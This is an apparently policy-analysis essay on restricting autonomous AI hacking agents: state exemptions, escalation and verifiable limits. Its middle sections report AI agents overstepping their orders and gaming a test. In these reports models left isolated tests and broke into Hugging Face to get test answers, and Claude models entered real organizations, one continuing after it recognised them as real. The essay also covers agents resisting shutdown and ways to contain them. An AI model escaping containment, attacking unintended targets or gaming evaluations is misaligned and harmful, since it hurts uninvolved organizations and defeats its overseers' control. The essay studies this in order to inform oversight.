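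A leaked agent might also stay useful for longer than a leaked exploit. Microsoft's patch closed the flaw that EternalBlue exploited, but no single patch would stop an agent that can find new flaws. However, better models appear every few months, so a stolen one loses its advantage over well-equipped defenders fairly soon.

Companies also have trouble keeping their models to themselves. According to *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026), in April 2026 Anthropic was investigating a report that outsiders had reached its restricted Mythos model through a vendor's systems, days after its limited release. The report concerned use of the model, which a company can cut off, and not theft of its weights, which would leave a copy the company couldn't recall.

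Defenders of an exemption can answer that criminals don't need the military's tools. Maschmeyer describes a small group of activists who used Claude and ChatGPT to steal 150 gigabytes of data from the Mexican government, guiding the models with more than 1,000 prompts. If commercial models are good enough, a military leak adds little to what criminals can already do, and restricting companies would prevent most of the harm. This argument is probably right for common crime, but it is less convincing for tools that governments build because commercial ones fall short. A leak of those tools would resemble the leak of EternalBlue.

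### Agents that exceed their orders

In July 2026 two leading AI companies disclosed that their own agents had broken into other organizations during tests. OpenAI (2026) reported that several of its models, including one it had not released, had left an isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks to measure their full ability. The models broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to a test, though no one had told them to attack the company. Hugging Face's security team, helped by AI agents, detected and stopped the intrusion.

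A monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on June 27, and on-call staff decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). According to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), the European Commission later examined an earlier case, from May, in which thousands of OpenAI agents allegedly ignored instructions and took control of a German website.

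OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three Claude models each got into the systems of at least one real organization. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

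| Model | What it did | Response to the signs |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Entered a real company that shared its name with the fictional target | Recognized that the systems were real and continued |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems | Considered the possibility, then concluded it was a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

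Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. It found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and suggests that clear instructions about which systems were in scope would probably have prevented the access. That is a fair reading of most of the runs, but it is less reassuring about Opus 4.7, which in some runs decided that the real company must be part of the exercise. A military agent in an unfamiliar network will often have to make a similar judgment about whether a machine is a legitimate target.

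David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the University of Montreal, makes this objection to ECHOTRIBBLE. He told Biddle that, because of how current AI fails, it is "incredibly dangerous" to give autonomous systems a mandate to "neutralize threats", and that AI systems had already knowingly attacked unintended targets. Krueger founded Evitable, which campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, so he has wider reasons to oppose the program. The Opus 4.7 runs partly support his claim about knowing attacks, though the model seems to have continued because it mistook the real company for part of the task, a distinction that matters little to that company.

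Militaries can reply that they test weapons thoroughly and can confine an agent better than a software company does, because they have secure networks and practice ranges, and a commander can limit an agent to a list of approved machines. The incidents also involved models running without the safeguards that companies put on their public products. Anthropic's newest model behaved best, so the problem may shrink, although three uncontrolled incidents are weak evidence of a trend.

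But these accidents happened during testing. Both companies believed they had confined their agents, and the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. Testing also gets harder as agents improve, since the test site has to hold a system built to break out of networks. Once a military agent is in use, its operators may want little contact with it, because the messages it sends back can reveal it. *When AI Runs the Operations* adds that systems built to defeat an enemy's defenses are also the most likely to be able to resist being switched off. The paper recommends technical safeguards but warns against relying on them alone.

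The European Commission's response shows how unevenly outside scrutiny would fall. It sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic in October. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one topic was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. On December 4 Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Fines can reach 3% of yearly sales. Some lawyers doubt that the EU's AI Act applies, because it exempts research and the break-ins happened during tests.

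An army whose agent did the same thing would face no such inquiry because of the Act's military exemption. The victims might never learn whose agent it was. OpenAI and Anthropic published their mistakes within weeks of finding them, but a government has strong reasons to hide a failed covert operation.

This argument applies much more strongly to autonomous attacks than to hacking in general, because an AI agent can choose a victim that nobody had in mind. Ordinary malware can also spread too far, as NotPetya did, but it can only do what its programmers wrote.

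### Speed, attribution and escalation

States have hacked each other for decades without starting a war over it, partly because people have run the operations and could pause or abort them. *When AI Runs the Operations* examines what happens without that check. It focuses on what it calls highly autonomous cyber-capable agents (HACCAs), which can conduct entire campaigns independently, at the level of the most sophisticated criminal groups and state hackers. To qualify, a system must at least be able to manage an operation that now takes roughly tens of experienced hackers several months and a million dollars.

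The 2025 espionage campaign falls short of this because humans supervised it. The paper, which predates the July disclosures, says that HACCAs could be feasible before the end of the decade.

They fear that HACCAs could start a war by accident, not that they would make governments want one. They consider such an accident unlikely but potentially catastrophic. Suppose that during a crisis an agent enters a military communications network to copy files, and the network also carries nuclear warnings. The defender detects the intruder but cannot tell whether it is spying or preparing for a first strike. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so the defender may not have time to find out.

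Uncertainty about who is responsible makes this worse. A government whose AI agent had strayed could truthfully deny ordering the attack, but its rival would have little reason to believe it. A similar problem arises with pre-positioning, which means placing hidden malware in another country's systems in peacetime for later use. A defender who finds such malware today can hope that nobody has ordered its use. That hope is less reassuring if the malware makes its own decisions, because it could act without an order.

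The authors think a blanket ban on HACCAs is unlikely to succeed because the agents are too valuable to militaries and intelligence agencies. They advise states to commit internationally not to use the agents against nuclear command, control and communications, and to affirm that existing norms against attacking critical infrastructure and civilian targets also apply to autonomous agents. In the United States, they would require executive-level approval and a written risk assessment for high-risk operations. These limits would bind states directly, but only in how they use the agents.

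Lennart Maschmeyer, a political scientist at Georgia Tech, expects AI to calm conflict between states. He argues that attackers depend on deception and defenders on detection, and that current models are much better at detection. The defenders' advantage should grow with the stakes, because large organizations have more data for their defensive systems to analyze and the hardest attacks need the most originality. Automation may even make the most advanced hackers less effective. His one exception is that frustrated attackers may gamble on a single dramatic strike, raising the risk of inadvertent escalation.

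His argument depends on both sides adopting AI, on defenders fixing flaws promptly and on AI keeping its present limitations. The third condition already looks doubtful. Three months after he published the argument in April 2026, OpenAI reported that its models had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in real systems, the kind of original work he thought they struggled with. But the same incident also supports his view, because Hugging Face's defenders caught the intrusion. In Anthropic's cases the victims noticed nothing, which fits his prediction that poorly defended organizations will suffer most.

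If Maschmeyer is right, the escalation argument is much weaker, but so is one of the main arguments for exempting states, because an advanced military would lose little by renouncing autonomous attacks that barely benefit it. The case for an exemption is strongest if agents are very effective in attack, but the danger of escalation would then be greater too.

### Fairness

A red line that binds only developers also has a diplomatic weakness. Suppose the United States proposed one while its army went on developing ECHOTRIBBLE. China's companies would take on new duties and perhaps inspections, but China would be no safer from American military hackers, so Chinese officials could reasonably doubt that the deal was worth accepting.

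One answer is that the exemption would also cover China's military. The bargain is at least even between two powers with large cyber programs, and both would gain if fewer criminals had dangerous tools. Countries without such programs would have a stronger complaint, because they would restrict their own companies and remain targets for every state the rule exempted.

Unequal rules can win wide acceptance. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes only five states as nuclear powers, and nearly every other country has joined it. In return, they got help with civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five would pursue disarmament talks. India stayed out, partly because it considered the terms discriminatory. This suggests that states will accept limits from powers that exempt themselves, but expect something in exchange. A red line that binds only developers would need a comparable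 offer, such as a promise by the exempt states not to use their AI agents against hospitals or power grids.

Even an exemption that applied equally to every state's military could undermine trust, because it would extend to military contractors. A company barred from building an attack agent for sale could build the same agent under a military contract, and a rival state's inspectors would find nothing wrong with its commercial products. The rival would then have reason to suspect any AI company with defense work, however carefully that company followed the rule.

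## Which limits on states could be written and checked

At least five limits on state programs, all narrower than a full ban, have some support among scientists or policy researchers.

| Limit | What it would forbid | What it would leave free |
|---|---|---|
| No capability | Having an AI system that could carry out a seriously damaging attack by itself | Hacking by people, with weaker AI tools |
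| Protected targets | Autonomous attacks on critical infrastructure or nuclear command | Most espionage, other targets, and attacks that people run |
| Human approval and shutdown | Operations that no official has approved or that nobody can stop | Any lawful target, once someone approves it |
| No uncontrolled release | Agents that spread beyond their target or escape control | Spying and aimed attacks by agents that stay where they are sent |
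| No peacetime pre-positioning | Hiding malware in another country's infrastructure for later sabotage | Espionage, and attacks once a war has begun |

### A ban on the capability

The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 wanted no AI system to be able to carry out a seriously damaging cyberattack by itself. Some systems probably can by now. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks built for practice attacks. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from a much harder range, with stronger security and no planted way in.

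The Zero Energy range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. Each model started on a machine connected to the network, but with no account there. It had to recover the scrambled password of the research division's chief administrator, which would give it control of that division's Windows systems. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models received only this goal. They ran experiments on the defenses and built or repaired their own tools.

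EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

Several conditions made the task easier. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and no security team, human or AI, responded to the intrusion. A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off because it worked badly in the simulation. The software lacked the latest patches, and a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal systems without breaking into the outer ones. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. But AISI noted that a larger budget, better scaffolding or a human guide could improve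 the results.

OpenAI rates a model's cyber ability as "Critical" if, among other things, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. AISI thinks its result supports that rating for both Astra models. The Beijing line is lower because it requires serious losses but not a hardened target. Many hospitals and companies are less well protected than Zero Energy, and an intruder with an administrator's powers can usually lock or delete an organization's files. So the capability line has probably been crossed, at least where the victim is poorly defended and the attacker can switch the safeguards off.

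Both Astra models are general-purpose systems, so to respect a capability ban, an army would have to give up leading AI models altogether, including for writing software and defending its own networks. An inspector with access to the model could check compliance for a few hundred dollars a run. But an army would be unlikely to give a foreign inspector that access, and nobody can measure a model's abilities by inspecting the building that houses it.

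### What an outsider can see

The other four limits concern what a state does with an agent, so a breach may leave evidence on the victim's computers. Suppose that a power company's control systems fail and its government suspects a foreign military agent. To show that the attack broke a rule on autonomy, investigators would have to get through five steps:

1. They detect an intrusion. This is easy after a blackout, but spies who only copy files can go unnoticed for months.
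2. They reconstruct what the intruder did, using the company's records and any code left behind.
3. They identify the author from the servers used, similarities to earlier attacks, and secret intelligence. The United States and Britain took nearly eight months to blame Russia publicly for NotPetya.
4. They establish how much of the work an AI did. Speed and odd mistakes are clues, but ordinary scripts are fast too.
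5. They establish whether a person approved the attack. The evidence for this is in the attacker's own orders and records.

Investigators can often complete the first two steps and sometimes the third. Anthropic could estimate how much of the 2025 espionage campaign the AI carried out because it ran the model, but the victims alone would have had much less evidence. The last step is harder because a command leaves the same traces whether an officer approved it or an unsupervised agent issued it.

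Large numbers of agents may also make it harder to identify who is responsible for their actions. Carnegie Endowment (2026) discusses a security lapse that exposed data about a large number of AI agents. Only 17,000 people were behind them, with an average of nearly ninety agents each, and the paper concludes that such conditions make identity and accountability much harder to trace.

Inspection could in principle settle the last two steps. In nuclear arms control, an inspector can count missiles without making them useless, but one who read a hacking unit's code and records would learn which software flaws it exploits and which networks it has entered. The inspector's government could then fix the flaws and remove the intruders. In his RUSI commentary, James A. Lewis calls third-party verification "technically difficult and politically unacceptable".

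Lewis suggests that states could instead exchange information on their military doctrines, cyber budgets and the size of their cyber forces. This might reveal a large buildup, but it wouldn't show how much an AI agent is allowed to do on its own. He also points to the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement whose members verify compliance with shared intelligence. Members have rarely breached it, he writes, because they agree that missile proliferation is dangerous. The United States and China have no comparable agreement about AI agents. Much of the intelligence for checking a cyber rule would also come from hacking the other side, which is a practical reason for the rule to exempt most espionage.

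### Attacks on infrastructure and nuclear command

Brianna Rosen and Jam Kraprayoon of IAPS propose that the United States and China ban autonomous attacks on critical infrastructure, according to a summary of their *Foreign Affairs* essay by the translation service Lara. The two countries would also adopt rules for reporting major incidents and share tools for managing crises. Other IAPS work adds nuclear command to the protected targets.

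The effects of such an attack would be hard to miss, but the attacker could deny that it was "autonomous". A government accused of blacking out a city could reply that an officer had approved every step. This would be a poor excuse in peacetime, because the UN's voluntary norms already condemn most such attacks. It could matter a great deal in wartime, however, because some power stations are then lawful targets and the accuser could not disprove the claim.

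Dropping the word would fix this. Checking a rule that protected a target from all cyberattacks, whether by people or agents, would require only the first three steps of the investigation. States might accept such a rule for hospitals, since it would add little to the law of armed conflict, which already protects them. A rule for power grids would take away an option that militaries want in wartime. Responsible Statecraft cites a RAND study, based on interviews with Chinese and American experts, which found that China may be relatively open to a mutual deal limiting attacks on critical infrastructure. The interviews are some evidence of interest, but they don't show that Beijing has offered such a deal.

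Nuclear command needs a different rule, one that forbids entering its networks at all, because a defender could mistake even spying for preparation for a first strike. James M. Acton, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, wrote in 2020 that unilateral restraint and agreed norms of behavior were both potentially workable in the short term. In *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (2021), Perkovich, Levite and other American and Chinese scholars assembled unclassified knowledge that the two countries could use to discuss the problem.

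According to *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), academic studies have found little correlation between cyberattacks and escalation, perhaps because most attacks do so little damage. But that explanation doesn't apply as well to nuclear command, where an intrusion could cause alarm without damaging anything.

A breach would be hard to prove in public. The victim might keep quiet to avoid revealing a weakness in its nuclear forces, and it might not know who was responsible. But a state has a selfish reason to stay out of a rival's nuclear networks, since it would be the target of any mistaken launch. The kind of restraint Acton describes can therefore last without inspectors, as long as leaders believe the danger is real.

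In November 2024 the presidents of the United States and China affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. RSIS's *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* stresses that the declaration covered only those decisions and not the wider use of AI in nuclear command. The declaration also contains no promise to keep hackers out of nuclear command systems.

### Human approval and a shutdown switch

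Theo Bearman and the IAPS researchers both want senior officials to approve risky operations, and Bearman also wants a way to stop the agent. To turn these ideas into an international rule, negotiators would first have to agree on what a person must approve.

Nobody could approve every step of an operation that moved as fast as the 2025 campaign. A workable rule could reserve a few decisions for people, such as choosing the target, entering a network that isn't on the approved list, and causing damage, and leave the rest to the agent. The Army documents that Biddle published describe agents that would identify and neutralize targets themselves, so the Army would have to change that plan or have a person confirm each target.

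A shutdown switch is harder to build for a military agent than for a company's chatbot, because an agent hidden in an enemy network may have almost no contact with its operators. They could give it a secret stop signal, or program it to delete itself if it leaves its assigned network or detects tampering. But an enemy who learned the stop signal could end the operation, so no army would demonstrate it to a rival. Automatic deletion avoids this problem but would sometimes end a mission needlessly, which would tempt commanders to loosen the settings.

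As a promise between rivals, this limit fails at the last step of the investigation. It is much more useful within one country, where legislators and inspectors with security clearances can read the approvals and the agent's logs and require tests of the shutdown switch. An international promise might still give them a standard to apply, but foreign governments would mostly have to take compliance on trust.

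### Agents that spread

The Global Call's examples include a ban on the "uncontrolled release" of cyberoffensive agents, and the Beijing scientists had a separate red line on self-replication. A version for states could forbid them to release an agent that copies itself onto computers outside its assigned target, or that its operators can't recall. It would have to allow some copying within a target network, a capability the Army wants ECHOTRIBBLE to have.

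Of the five limits, this one depends least on knowing what happened inside the attacking state. When an agent spreads, many victims in several countries have copies of it, which security companies can analyze before comparing findings, as they did with NotPetya. Nobody has to establish whether an officer approved anything, because the spread itself breaches the limit. It may still be unclear who wrote the agent, especially if criminals stole it and released it.

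The rule should probably cover accidents and tests as well as attacks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a British government test that went wrong on July 28, 2026. AISI had given agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters. In 10 of 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. The institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers, contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, and published an account a week later. The agents were acting outside their instructions, so a rule that applied only to deliberate release would not have covered this case. A military unit would have more reason to stay silent about such an incident, but it could not count on secrecy once its agent was on strangers' computers.

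States would also give up relatively little by accepting this limit. An army rarely gains from hitting computers it did not choose, and the copies it leaves there help its enemies study its methods. But the limit would leave the most worrying deliberate attack legal, since an agent that disables a power grid and stops there has not spread.

### Malware left in place

Lewis offers a sample norm on pre-positioning, under which states would "refrain in peacetime from placing malware" on foreign infrastructure they might later want to disrupt. He concedes that this would make attacks harder, that no nation will give up surprise attack, and that states could argue about what counts as peacetime. He still thinks such an agreement would be stabilizing.

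The norm would apply to human hackers too, so nobody would have to prove that an AI was involved. But AI autonomy makes the problem more urgent. Rosen and Kraprayoon of IAPS expect that agents could soon embed themselves in critical sectors and lie dormant for long periods before deleting data on a massive scale.

The best-known recent case shows that outsiders can detect pre-positioning and how they then argue about it. In May 2023 the US government formally warned about Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored intrusion campaign. Statecraft & Strategy's *A Widening Chinese Challenge in Cyberspace* (2026) treats that warning as a historic turning point. In February 2024 US agencies said the choice of targets did not fit ordinary espionage and that the hackers were preparing to disrupt infrastructure. China denied responsibility. *The Cyber Gap*, by Ferren, Segal and Doshi, also describes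 Chinese hacking as a way to gain leverage in peacetime and cause havoc in a conflict.

The Volt Typhoon hackers relied heavily on stolen passwords and on tools already present in their victims' systems. A norm against "placing malware" could therefore miss much of what they did, and a better text would also forbid keeping hidden access. The purpose of that access would be harder to prove, because spies keep hidden access too. Investigators can infer the purpose from the target. A small water utility has few secrets worth stealing, so hidden access there suggests sabotage. The inference is much weaker for a telephone network, which is valuable to both spies and saboteurs.

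### The 2015 pledge on trade secrets

The 2015 pledge between the United States and China had a similar weakness. It banned the theft of trade secrets only if the thief acted "with the intent of providing commercial advantage" to companies. A victim could show that someone had copied its designs, and perhaps that the thief was in China, but not why the thief wanted them. This left room for the dispute over national security. A rule against "autonomous" attacks would likewise depend on a fact that only the accused state can establish.

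The G20 leaders soon adopted nearly the same wording for all their countries. But there was no agreed way to judge whether a country had violated the pledge, and Lewis writes that the United States did not object when Chinese entities resumed commercial espionage.

The pledge may have had some effect before it collapsed. In 2016 the security company FireEye reported a sharp fall in successful intrusions by China-based groups, though the fall began in 2014, before the pledge. FireEye could see the trend from its customers' networks, so outsiders may be able to tell whether a state is hacking less overall, even if they can't prove why it carried out a particular operation. That favors limits on visible results, such as the spread of an attack or damage to a named type of target, over limits on motives or approvals.

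### Where governments stand

The UN's Global Mechanism on cyber security, its new permanent forum, is the obvious place to negotiate such limits. It meets in plenary every year and has a working group on threats, norms and international law. But it is open to every member state and decides by consensus, so any one of them could block an agreement. Lewis thinks states could at least use it to update the existing norms for AI, but he says China and Russia in particular resist the participation of companies. This is a serious problem for limits on AI agents, because a company, Anthropic, had the best evidence of how the 2025 campaign worked.

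The September 2026 text on lethal autonomous weapons is unlikely to help much. It comes from talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Earlier drafts described systems that combine a weapon with technology that can select and engage a target without human intervention. An agent that deletes files on a server doesn't fit that description well, although malware that made a chemical plant explode might come closer.

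In September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue and an AI incident channel with China, Axios reported. Such a channel would be most useful for agents that spread by accident. A government whose agent had escaped could warn its rival and explain how to recognize and stop it. The rival would be more likely to believe this warning than a bare denial, because the government would lose its tool by giving it.

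President Trump and President Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account called for keeping AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement. If the agreement covers cyber operations, it resembles a requirement for human approval, the limit that outsiders are least able to check.

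Britain wants a broader agreement. On November 30 the Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use the country's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. It is unclear from these topics whether the compact would bind armed forces. If it did, disclosure of incidents could be valuable, since AISI has already shown that a government body can report its own agents' misconduct.

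The Global Call asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. By December 5 they had not announced an agreement, and Britain's compact will come in 2027 at the earliest.
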